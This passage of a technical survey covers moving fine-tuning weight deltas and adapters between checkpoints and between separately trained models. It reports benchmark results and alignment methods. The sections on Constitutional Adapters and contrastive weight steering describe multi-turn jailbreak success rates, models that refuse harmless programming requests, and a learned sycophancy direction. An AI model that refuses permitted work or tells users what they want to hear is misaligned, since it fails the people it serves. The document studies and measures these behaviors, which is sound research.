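Their explanation is a weaker property, weight disentanglement. A set of deltas is disentangled if each one changes the model's outputs on the inputs of its own task and leaves its outputs on the other tasks' inputs alone. With τ₁, τ₂ and so on for the deltas and α₁, α₂ for their coefficients, the output must split into separate parts:

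f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + …

Here g₁ is zero except on the inputs of task 1, g₂ is zero except on those of task 2, and g₀ covers everything else. Each part may respond nonlinearly to its delta. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a model falls short of this by counting how often a prediction on one task changed when they added another task's delta. Such changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became more common once the coefficients passed 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. When they fine-tuned the same architecture from random weights, the individual models reached 48.5 percent on average, but adding up their deltas gave 5.5 percent, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3 percent.

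This theory is about combining deltas on one checkpoint, but it also covers transfer. Adding the edit δ to the target gives θ(source) + d + δ, where d is the change from later training, which is the source with two deltas added. If d and δ are disentangled, the later training doesn't change the model's behavior on the edit's inputs, and the edit works at the target as it did at the source. This is plausible when the later training is narrow. Continued pretraining fits the theory less well, because it covers many kinds of text, probably including text like the edit's prompts, and may move the weights much further than fine-tuning on a single image task.

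Fine-tuning can also be designed to make deltas more linear. In tangent-space fine-tuning, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the model. Adding the eight resulting deltas gave 76.5 percent accuracy in the smallest model, compared with 71.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, and 88.5 percent in the largest, compared with 85.1. To make the smallest model forget a task, they subtracted that task's delta. Accuracy on the task fell to 10.9 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for an ordinary delta, with about the same loss of general accuracy.

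Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* why ordinary deltas are often close to linear anyway. After one step of gradient descent on all of a task's data, the delta is exactly the negative gradient times the step size η. Adding such deltas from several tasks is then the same as taking one training step on all the tasks together. Further steps introduce errors that are proportional to η² and depend on curvature, and *Model Merging* notes that these build up gradually. On image tasks, the gradients from the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the gradient from the first pass. Combining models after a single pass worked about as well as combining fully trained ones.

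Brief training keeps a delta close to linear at its own checkpoint, but that doesn't ensure it will transfer to a distant target. A one-step delta at the source is −η times the source's gradient, and the target's own delta would be −η times the target's gradient. Halving η halves both deltas and the gap between them, so the relative error stays the same. In the two-weight example, any multiple of (0, 1), however small, has twice the effect at the target that it has at the source.

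Formal guarantees exist only for much simpler models. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer, single-head transformer (the usual architecture of language models) trained on yes-or-no classification. One delta is added at full strength and a second with coefficient λ. If the tasks are unrelated or help each other, the model learns both as long as λ is at least 1 − α + β, where α is the correlation between the tasks and β is a small constant. There is no such guarantee for tasks that contradict each other. In an experiment with colored digits, two contradictory tasks ended up 16.7 and 33.7 points below their separately fine-tuned models, even with the best coefficient found. If later training similarly contradicts an edit, changing the coefficient probably won't make the transfer work.

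Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, find that deltas need only be local and approximately linear. They fine-tune an ordinary network while training its internal activations to match those of a linearized copy. They also penalize weight changes in directions of high curvature, estimated on a broad reference dataset, to discourage the delta from affecting unrelated inputs.

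They also added eight deltas to the smallest CLIP model. With a coefficient of 1, ordinary deltas gave 32.0 percent accuracy, below the unedited model's 48.4 percent, while theirs gave 88.3 percent. Choosing the best coefficient raised the ordinary result to 73.5 percent and did not change theirs. Using only the curvature penalty came closer to the full method's result than only matching the activations, so keeping an edit local seems to matter more than making it linear. Training with their method takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

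All of these experiments added deltas to the checkpoints they were trained from. Making a delta linear at its source checkpoint reduces δᵀHδ, the edit's interaction with itself. Transfer also requires a small dᵀHδ. When the effects of later training aren't known in advance, a training method can reduce that term only indirectly, by limiting the edit's effect on unrelated inputs.

### Equal loss and equal behavior

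Even if a delta changed the loss by the same amount at both checkpoints, it could do so through different outputs. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) built image classifiers that reach a low loss in different ways. They added a small box to each training picture, whose position indicated the correct class. A network trained on these pictures relied on the box, so its accuracy fell sharply when they moved the box at random. A network trained without boxes did equally well wherever the box was. A curved path of low loss joined the two networks, but a straight one did not, even after they reordered one network's units to match the other's.

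Lubana and colleagues conclude that if two models are not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, they use different mechanisms. The portability argument needs the converse, that linearly connected models use the same mechanism, and this doesn't follow. The image classifiers Yunis studied, for example, were linearly connected but made different mistakes. The converse does have some support as a rule of thumb. Lubana and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning, which often leaves a model linearly connected to its starting point, can fail to remove its reliance on a misleading cue.

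Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a language model can do. In experiments by Shivagunde and colleagues, the pretraining method with the lowest perplexity at 350 million parameters (17.4) did worse on several groups of tests, including some of reasoning and knowledge, than a method with a perplexity of 19.6. The researchers also used loss to predict the average test scores of 90 checkpoints, predicting each model size from the other two. The predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores, which rose to 0.91 when they added eight measurements of the weights and the loss landscape. Loss accounts for most of the variation in broad ability, but an edit may concern something much narrower.

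A stricter definition of "the same effect" would make the premise true, but results about basins would no longer support the argument, because they concern average loss on general data. Under this definition, we would measure the loss on the edit's own prompts, or compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. If these agree on every prompt, the behavior is the same by definition.

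### What the theory predicts

A similar expansion gives a prediction for the scaling coefficient. Let L now be the loss on the task that the edit is meant to teach, with gradient g and curvature matrix K at the target. Adding λδ changes this loss by about

λ g·δ + ½ λ² δᵀKδ

If the loss curves upward along the delta, the best coefficient is −(g·δ) / (δᵀKδ). In the two-weight example, with a desired output of 2, this gives 0.5, the value that repaired the transfer earlier. These approximations are reliable only for fairly small movements, but they lead to predictions that experiments can contradict:

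- For a given delta, the error should grow roughly in proportion to the distance between source and target. The share of gain recovered should therefore decline gradually, with no sudden drop at the edge of a basin, although right-or-wrong scoring can make a gradual decline look sudden. Distance here means movement of the weights, and the number of training steps is only a rough substitute for it.
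- At a given distance, larger deltas should usually lose a larger share of their gain, because the second-order terms grow with the square of the delta's size. Shrinking the delta reduces only this part of the error.
- The best coefficient at the target need not be 1. If the target responds to the delta more strongly or more weakly on all prompts alike, a new coefficient should restore the effect. If the response differs from prompt to prompt, no single coefficient can. And if g·δ is positive at the target, even a small amount of the delta makes the task loss worse.
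- Two deltas of the same size can fare very differently on the same target. Edits should transfer best when the later training hardly affected the prompts they concern.
- A high barrier is a warning, since it suggests a long movement or strong curvature, and both tend to increase the mismatch. A barrier near zero should be much less informative. Barriers and transfer errors may rise together within a lineage simply because both grow with distance. To find out whether the barrier adds any information, researchers would have to compare targets at equal distances from the source but with different barriers.

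## Moving deltas between checkpoints of one model line

Most people who have moved deltas between checkpoints did it to avoid repeating post-training. Their papers report benchmark scores for a few well-known open models but seldom report the distance between the source and target weights. The scores are still enough to test some of the predictions above.

### Chat behavior after more pretraining

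Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 as a base model and a chat model, both trained mainly on English. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) made a chat model for Traditional Chinese by further training the 13-billion-parameter base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, then adding the delta from Meta's base model to its chat model. GPT-4 graded the resulting model's answers to 80 translated questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and they averaged 7.03. Fine-tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and responses instead of adding the delta gave an average of 6.13, and adding the delta after this fine-tuning gave 7.37.

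They also put Meta's finished chat model through the Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning. It scored 6.46, almost a point below the model that received the delta last. On seven kinds of risky prompt, with 200 prompts of each kind, it gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 3.4 percent for the model that received the delta last and 21.4 percent for the one with no chat delta. So the chat training partly survived, but adding the delta afterwards worked better, as in the Llama 3 comparison described earlier.

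The delta also carried over a tendency to answer in English. When Huang and colleagues added it to a second Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA, only 20.9 percent of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Adding half the delta instead raised this to 99.9 percent, but the average grade fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 percent. Half the delta worked better on a version of Chinese-LLaMA that had already been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. The resulting model always answered in Chinese, scored 7.89 and gave unsafe answers to 1.5 percent of the insult prompts. Scaling down a delta weakens all its effects together, so it can remove an unwanted behavior and keep a wanted one only if the target model already has part of the wanted behavior.

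In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether new knowledge survives adding an old delta. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about a subject absent from its earlier training data, then added the delta between Llama 3.1's base and Instruct versions (Instruct is Meta's later name for its chat models). At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, the resulting model correctly answered 76.7 percent of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct models got none right.

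The smaller model scored 73.9 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, compared with 71.5 for the ordinary Instruct model. However, it lost 9 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 11 on BFCL, a test of calling software tools. The larger model lost 1 and 4 points. Cao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including imperfect transfer and the way they ended the extra pretraining. They would have needed a model fine-tuned directly after that pretraining to separate these causes.

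### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

The best-known result comes from Lin and colleagues, who swapped the instruction-tuning deltas of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the 3.0 delta to the 3.1 base model raised its IFEval score from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own 3.1 Instruct. The published version of the paper also reports a gain of 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose only from 19.3 to 29.9, far below 3.1 Instruct's 50.3. MMLU fell from 66.8 to 65.1, whereas Meta's own post-training had raised it to 72.9. As a share of the gain from Meta's post-training, the change from adding the 3.0 delta was 106% on IFEval, 34% on MATH and −28% on MMLU.

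These figures suggest that instruction-following is portable and mathematics isn't. But the two Instruct models had different post-training, so the shares compare an old recipe with a newer one. It is more informative to compare what each delta does on the other base model with what it did on its own:

| Test | 3.0 delta on 3.0 | 3.0 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
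| IFEval (instructions) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 | +42.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 | +27.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 | +27.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +2.7 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 | +3.3 |

The 3.0 delta improved competition mathematics only modestly, by 11.5 points on the model it came from and 10.6 on the newer model. Its small drop in MMLU also carried over. The 3.1 delta improves competition mathematics much more, and most of that gain carries over too. On this pair of models, a delta mostly transfers the effects of its own post-training, whatever the subject. The exceptions are GPQA and MMLU, where the 3.1 delta kept only about 40 and 55 percent of its gain. This may be because both tests depend heavily on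 stored knowledge, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for that.

Cao and colleagues evaluated the 3.0-to-3.1 transfer on twelve tests and found the same pattern. At 8 billion parameters, the model with the transferred delta scored 28.9 on MATH, close to the 27.6 of 3.0 Instruct and far below the 49.7 of 3.1 Instruct. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, it scored 51.9, compared with 48.9 for 3.0 Instruct and 82.1 for 3.1 Instruct.

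Cao and colleagues report that, at 70 billion parameters, the 3.1 base model with the 3.0 delta added reached about 95 percent of 3.1 Instruct's performance. It averaged 75.9 over the twelve tests, compared with 76.2 for 3.0 Instruct and 80.1 for 3.1 Instruct. The delta worked on the new base, but a team already running 3.0 Instruct would have gained nothing on these tests by switching to the combined model. At 8 billion parameters, it would have gained one point.

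They also tried to predict the score after a transfer by adding the gain that the delta produced on its source to the target's score before the delta. For each model size, they compared more than 500 predictions with actual results. The predictions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in actual scores, which averaged about 98 percent of the predicted ones. The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because some tests are so much harder than others that any reasonable guess would correlate well with the results. The fit would probably be worse if they had predicted gains instead of scores.

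Cao and colleagues then scaled the 3.0 delta by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it to 3.1. Scores changed little over much of that range and mostly peaked near 1, so the two base models evidently respond to the delta about equally strongly. The 3.0 and 3.1 deltas also point in similar directions, which Cao and colleagues attribute to shared post-training data, but the delta of a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama 3.1 was nearly orthogonal to Meta's.

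Several other deltas have crossed between these releases:

- Tülu 3 is a different post-training of Llama 3.1 that ends in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues added its delta to the 3.0 base model, whose GSM8K score rose from 55.6 to 85.1. Tülu 3 itself scores 87.9.
- Cao and colleagues took a medical model built on Llama 3.0 and added its delta to the 3.1 base model. Its average on six medical tests was 89.8, compared with 93.0 for the original medical model and 77.5 for 3.0 Instruct.
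- Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 3.0 Instruct on three languages and added each delta to 3.1 Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, Turkish rose from 27.7 to 43.2 and Malagasy from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala slipped from 33.0 to 32.3. The new model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned old one, which had scored 29.0.

However, Llama 3.0 and 3.1 may be an unusually easy pair to move deltas between, because the two base models score within about two points of each other on all six of Lin and colleagues' tests.

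### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

For a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, from the family that preceded Olmo 3. Its pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on better web text and material for science and mathematics. They took three checkpoints from the first stage, M1, M2 and M3, saved after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into the second stage. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each of the resulting deltas, Δ1 to Δ5, to the other four checkpoints. The GSM8K scores were:

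| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + Δ1 | | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + Δ2 | 19.0 | | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + Δ3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + Δ4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | | 77.1 |
| + Δ5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The best transfer, Δ4 on M5, added 11.6 points, compared with 10.0 from direct fine-tuning, so the share of the gain recovered was 1.16. In the other direction, Δ5 on M4 recovered 0.75. Δ3 recovered 0.48 on M5, and Δ2 recovered 0.43 on M3. The worst transfer, Δ1 on M5, lowered the score from 65.5 to 19.6, a share of −4.6. (The paper's running text gives the lower score as 10.6, but two of its tables give 19.6.) The share is so extreme partly because direct fine-tuning adds only 10 points to M5, but a 46-point loss is severe in itself.

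Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger checkpoints make better use of a transferred delta, and that transfer works best when source and target are close together in a linearly connected region. They see M1, M2 and M3 as one group and M4 and M5 as another. But they inferred the connectivity from the transfer scores instead of measuring barriers, so it isn't independent evidence for why the scores came out as they did.

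Some of the paper's own results are also hard to explain by connectivity. The barrier and the distance between M3 and M5 are the same in both directions, yet adding Δ3 to M5 produced about half of the available gain, while adding Δ5 to M3 produced none.

The outcome also depends on the benchmark. Adding Δ1 to M4 cut its GSM8K score from 64.5 to 27.5 but raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 11.6 to 19.2. Both scores come from the same model, so a barrier between M1 and M4 can't by itself explain why one fell and the other rose.

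In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues added the full instruction-tuning delta from the finished OLMo 2 to M3. IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, the same 52.6-point gain that the delta produces on the finished base model. GSM8K rose by 15.8 points, compared with 18.1 on the finished base model. If a barrier separates M3 from the later checkpoints, it did not hinder this transfer.

The training data could instead explain the break in the grid between M3 and M4, where the second stage begins. In those 6,000 steps, the untouched model's GSM8K score rose from 24.4 to 64.5, after rising only 11 points in the previous 629,000 steps. With Δ1 added, M3, M4 and M5 score 32.0, 27.5 and 19.6, a fairly steady decline, so the sudden change is in the untouched scores. Δ1 seems to make a model do mathematics the way an early checkpoint does, which helps a model that hasn't learned a better way but overrides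 what M4 and M5 learned in the second stage.

The same explanation applies to transfers in the other direction. Fine-tuning added 36 points to M3 but only 11 to M4, because M4 had already learned most of its mathematics in pretraining. Δ4 contains only the changes from fine-tuning, not that earlier learning, so adding Δ4 to M3 does almost nothing.

The change of data probably doesn't fully explain the losses either. Within the first stage, where the kind of data stayed the same, no transfer recovered even half of the gain. For Δ3, the share recovered tends to be lower where more training separates source and target. It was 0.37 on M4 (6,000 steps away), 0.48 on M5 (12,000 steps), 0.18 on M2 (329,000 steps) and 0.03 on M1 (629,000 steps), the worst result in the stage. This broadly fits the prediction that errors grow with distance, although the share was higher on M5 than on the nearer M4.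 The checkpoints are public, so anyone could measure the distances and barriers between them.

Deltas helped stronger targets more, at least at the extremes. Lin and colleagues also applied the instruction-tuning deltas to a checkpoint so early that its MMLU score was 25.0, the same as random guessing. The delta from the finished Instruct model raised the checkpoint's IFEval score from 12.2 to 13.3 and cut its MMLU score to 1.4. The checkpoint apparently had no ability yet for the delta to build on.

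The damage from a failed transfer may be easy to repair with further fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all 20 combinations in the grid on the mathematics examples, and each ended with a higher GSM8K score than direct fine-tuning had produced. Even M5 with Δ1, which had started from 19.6, reached 78.6, compared with 75.5 for direct fine-tuning. Part of this advantage may come from extra training, because the delta already contains one full run on those examples. On M5, the choice of delta changed the final score by less than two points.

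### Updates that break old adapters

Khan and colleagues transferred LoRA changes successfully, but usually to a model that had itself been updated with LoRA. In one experiment they instead updated all the weights of Mistral-7B, using a large set of instructions and answers. The old LoRA changes still raised accuracy on all seven tasks, for example from 20.6 to 41.2 percent on GSM8K. Every score was within three points of the score on the same task after the LoRA update. We can't compute the share of the gain recovered because there is no directly fine-tuned version of this target to compare with.

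Real releases can be much harder to cross. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2-7B and InternLM2-7B and moved them to the next releases, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B, which they describe as continued pretraining of the earlier ones. One adapter for each model learned mathematics and another learned programming:

| Test | Old model, old adapter | New model, old adapter | New model, new adapter | New model, masked adapter |
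|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | 44.1 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 62.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| InternLM, GSM8K | 74.4 | 39.5 | 79.6 | 77.6 |
| InternLM, MATH | 28.9 | 25.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| InternLM, HumanEval | 47.6 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 64.0 |

The second column of scores shows the plain transfer. The mathematics adapters fell to about half their old GSM8K score in both families. The programming adapters transferred well, and on Qwen the old adapter matched a new one. Both kinds of adapter were moved across the same model updates, so how much a release has changed does not by itself determine whether a delta will carry over to it.

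A third Qwen adapter, for common-sense questions, did well on some tests and failed on others. It scored 92.3 percent on one set of science questions but 18.1 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Other kinds of small adapter failed too. An adapter built with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, averaged 55.2 percent over eight common-sense tests after the transfer, while a new DoRA adapter trained on Qwen2.5 averaged 87.8 percent.

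To find out why, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the old and new models on the same mathematics data and compared their activations. The activation patterns were similar in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, but differed in the feedforward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge. Gu and colleagues concluded that an adapter learns to rely on knowledge in particular places, and that updating the model moves that knowledge.

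Their remedy is to randomly zero out some of the units in the feedforward layers, or the whole output of some of those layers, at each step of training the adapter on the old model, so that the adapter can't depend on any of them. On Qwen, the adapter trained this way scored 84.6 on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for the ordinary one (last column of the table). But BoolQ rose only to 63.3, compared with 72.6 for a new adapter.

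This is the clearest evidence that connectivity between two checkpoints doesn't determine whether a delta will transfer. Both adapters were trained on the same examples and source checkpoint, then moved to the same target, so the barrier between source and target was identical. Yet only one transferred successfully. The deltas differed in how strongly they interacted with the update, which is the term dᵀHδ from the previous section. Masking appears to reduce that interaction even when the update isn't known in advance. Gu and colleagues' explanation, that masking makes the adapter rely on stable attention patterns, is plausible, but the masked adapter might also just be more tolerant of any disturbance in the feedforward layers.

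*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), one of the few papers to look for signs that a delta will fail, found that adding weight deltas worked for some models and setups but not others. It worked more reliably where the deltas being compared had a higher cosine similarity. The paper describes this result as preliminary and correlational. This result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that Meta's two deltas point in similar directions. However, cosine similarity is of little use for predicting failure if one of the deltas has to come from fine-tuning the target, because anyone who has done that no longer needs the transfer.

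### From a base model to its instruct version

A delta from a base model can also be applied to the instruct model made from it. The two models differ by post-training, which usually changes the weights only modestly.

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used this method for safety. The researchers had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out how its models should behave. They also had it write a control set of the same kind, based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They trained one LoRA adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to cancel what the adapters had learned only from the documents' style. None of the training documents contained a harmful request or an attempt to trick a model into answering one (a jailbreak).

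The adapters were trained on base models, and the resulting weight changes were added to the instruct versions. On Qwen3.5-4B, an attack that escalates over many turns succeeded 99.2 percent of the time without the adapter. Adding the adapter cut this by 16, 22 or 34 percentage points, depending on the training seed, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Lowet and Kurzeja then trained adapters directly on the instruct versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and compared them with the transferred ones. They call the difference "marginal and inconsistent". The two kinds resisted single-prompt attacks about equally well, but adapters trained on the instruct model did better against attacks spread over several turns, especially in Qwen. The transferred adapters often did less harm to other abilities. For example, Qwen often refused ordinary programming tasks with an adapter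 trained on the instruct model but attempted them with a transferred one. Results on one attack differed by as much as 18 points between seeds, so a moderate advantage for either kind could easily go unnoticed.

In Qwen, these adapters change only the attention matrices, which Gu and colleagues found to be the most stable part of the network across releases. That may have made the transfer easier, but Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare these adapters with ones on the feedforward layers.

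Other researchers already transfer adapters from base to instruct models for convenience. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training adapters on the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, then loading them onto the instruct and chat versions for testing so that the models would follow the multiple-choice format. *GIFT* (2026) makes the transfer part of the training method. It takes the instruct model into account while training the adapter on the base model, then merges the adapter into the instruct model.

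Contrastive weight steering also subtracts one fine-tuned delta from another, but it uses opposite behaviors instead of a neutral control. To build a direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, its developers instruct a model to be sycophantic and collect its answers to simple questions. They collect a second set under the opposite instruction. They then remove the instructions and fine-tune the original model separately on each set, which gives weights θ₊ and θ₋. The direction is

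w = θ₊ − θ₋

Both fine-tuned models started from the same weights, so w is also the difference between their deltas. Taking this difference largely cancels what the two runs taught in common, such as answer format. Adding a multiple of w makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes the model less so. On questions unlike those used in training, steering with w changed the substance of the answers as well as their tone, and it worked better than adding a direction to the model's activations.

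The sycophancy direction also works on models that have already had other fine-tuning. In one test, the developers fine-tuned a model on greatest common divisor problems where the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. The fine-tuning had taught the model to agree with the user, and subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced this tendency.

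In another test, they fine-tuned a model never to refuse school math questions, then gave it harmful requests worded like math questions. Adding a direction for refusal made the model refuse more of these requests. But mixing some refusals into the fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well, so a developer who still controls the training may not need a separate delta.

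## Moving deltas between separately pretrained models

When two checkpoints come from the same pretraining run, a given weight usually has a similar function in both, so a delta from one can work on the other without adjustment. Separately pretrained models lack this correspondence, even if they have the same architecture. Moving a delta between them usually requires first working out how the parts of one model match the parts of the other.

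### Why raw addition should fail

As we saw earlier, a network's function doesn't depend on the order of its hidden units. Researchers call this permutation symmetry.

Suppose a small network takes two inputs, p and q, and has two hidden units that each copy one input. Model B is model A with its units swapped:

```
           unit 1   unit 2   output weights   output
Model A      p        q          (3, 1)       3p + q
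Model B      q        p          (1, 3)       3p + q
```

Someone fine-tunes model A to rely more on p, which raises its first output weight from 3 to 4. The delta for the output weights is (1, 0), and model A now outputs 4p + q. Adding the same delta to model B changes its output weights to (2, 3), so it outputs 3p + 2q, which strengthens q instead of p. Swapping the delta's entries to (0, 1) before adding it gives model B the intended output of 4p + q.

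The swap also creates a barrier. Averaging the two models' weights leaves each hidden unit with the average of p and q and sets both output weights to 2, so the output is 2p + 2q instead of 3p + q.

The units in a real network can be ordered in far more ways. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated in *Git Re-Basin* that reordering units gives ResNet-50, an image classifier, about 10^55,109 equivalent settings of its weights. Only the random seed determines which of them a training run reaches.

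Raw addition can have almost no effect or do serious damage. Two papers report results for the same pair of CLIP models, which share an architecture but were trained on different sets of captioned images. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* reports an average gain of 0.3 points from raw addition on eight image classification tasks. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, report a loss of 8 points. The scaling coefficient probably explains the difference. Son and colleagues added the whole delta, whereas the 0.3-point gain came from the best coefficient found in a search, and a coefficient near zero leaves the target almost unchanged.

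### Reordering the units

Git Re-Basin, an early remedy, looks for the order of one model's units that best matches the other's. A permutation matrix P describes the reordering, and the weights W and biases b change as follows:

```
this layer:   W → PW,   b → Pb
next layer:   W → WPᵀ
```

Ainsworth and colleagues found the order of the units in three ways. The first matched units with similar activations, which took one pass through the training data. The second matched units with similar weights, which needed no data and usually finished within minutes, although the algorithm finds only an approximate solution. The third learned the order through training, which worked best but took far more computation.

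Matching the units of two ResNets trained separately on small photographs removed the barrier between them, but a barrier remained for models trained on ImageNet. Ainsworth and colleagues argued that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once the units are in matching order. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the claim can hold only for the solutions that ordinary training usually finds.

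Transformers are harder to reorder. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and matching all the units at once can mix units from different heads, which changes what the layer computes. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, require both to be in the same order. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, solved both problems with TransFusion, a method that requires no data. It pairs the heads of the two models by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units. It then matches units within each pair and adjusts the residual connections to agree, before reordering the delta the same way and adding it to the target.

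On four image tasks, TransFusion's reordered deltas raised the accuracy of a CLIP model by 0.2 to 5 points. Raw deltas lowered it on all four, by as much as 22 points, and deltas reordered with Git Re-Basin changed it by no more than a point. Accuracy on a separate set of pictures fell by less than half a point with TransFusion, but by 16 points with two of the raw deltas. Reordering thus prevents most of the damage that raw deltas cause, but it carries over little of the skill. The gain on reading house numbers rose from 3.6 to 10.5 points when the researchers used ten labelled pictures per class to set a separate coefficient for each layer.

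TransFusion also lowered the loss along the line between the weights of two vision transformers trained separately on small photographs. The transfers used different models, but together the two results suggest that lowering this loss need not improve transfer much.

### Learning a rotation

Reordering can only match units one to one, but two models may divide the same information among their units differently. A rotation can mix units while preserving lengths and angles. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, learn a matrix U for each layer and replace the delta ΔW with UᵀΔWU. A penalty during training keeps U close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves the delta's size and rank, and a LoRA change stays low-rank.

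Kawamoto and colleagues trained these matrices on 100 labelled pictures for each of eight tasks, then added all eight rotated deltas to one target model. Its average accuracy rose from 51.8 to 71.9 percent, while adding the raw deltas gave 51.5 percent. Fine-tuning the target on the same pictures gave 72.9 percent, so the rotated deltas recovered 95 percent of the gain from fine-tuning on 100 pictures per task. Fine-tuning on the full datasets would probably have raised accuracy much further, which would make this share smaller.

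It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the source model. Each U has as many entries as the weight matrix it adjusts and is trained on labelled examples of the task, so part of the gain could come from that training. Training rotations for a random delta of the same size would test this, but Kawamoto and colleagues don't include this comparison.

### Filtering by the target's gradient

GradFix, the method of masking by gradient signs mentioned earlier, doesn't try to match units at all. It computes the target's gradient g on a few labelled examples and keeps an entry of the delta only if that entry would lower the target's loss:

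```
keep δᵢ if it has the opposite sign to gᵢ;  otherwise set it to 0
```

Every remaining entry then contributes negatively to g·δ, so adding a small enough multiple of the masked delta must lower the loss. Gradients from individual examples are noisy, so the method uses the majority sign across examples for each gradient entry.

GradFix raised average accuracy on five tasks from 54.5 to 64.5 percent using one labelled image per class. Full fine-tuning reached 94.7 percent, so GradFix achieved 0.25 of its gain. Taking the signs from the target's own fine-tuning delta instead of its gradient gave 85.7 percent, but that delta isn't available in practice. Using random signs didn't improve accuracy.

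The failure of random signs shows that the gradient matters, but it doesn't show that the source delta does. Rinaldi and colleagues also tested a variant of GradFix that kept only the size of each entry in the delta and took every sign from the gradient. Its accuracy was 64.2 percent, almost the same as before, even though it discarded the direction in which the source's fine-tuning moved each weight. GradFix may therefore be closer to a single training step on the target, with step sizes taken from the source, than to a transfer of what the source learned. Those step sizes may still help, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same few pictures averaged only 59.9 percent. Testing the method with equal or random step sizes would show whether they do.

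### Aligning activations

When two models have different widths, their weight matrices have different shapes, so a delta can't simply be reordered or masked to fit. THESEUS, the method in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, runs the same examples through both models and compares their activations. Let X_A and X_B hold the activations at the same point in the source and the target. THESEUS looks for a matrix R, with perpendicular rows of length 1, that brings X_A R as close as possible to X_B. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has a direct solution:

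```
factor  X_Aᵀ X_B = U Σ Vᵀ   (singular value decomposition)
then    R = U Vᵀ
```

THESEUS computes one such matrix for each layer's inputs and another for its outputs, and uses them to translate the delta:

δ(target) = R_outᵀ δ(source) R_in

If the target is at least as wide as the source, this preserves the delta's size. The examples need no labels, but the main results use a coefficient chosen on labelled data.

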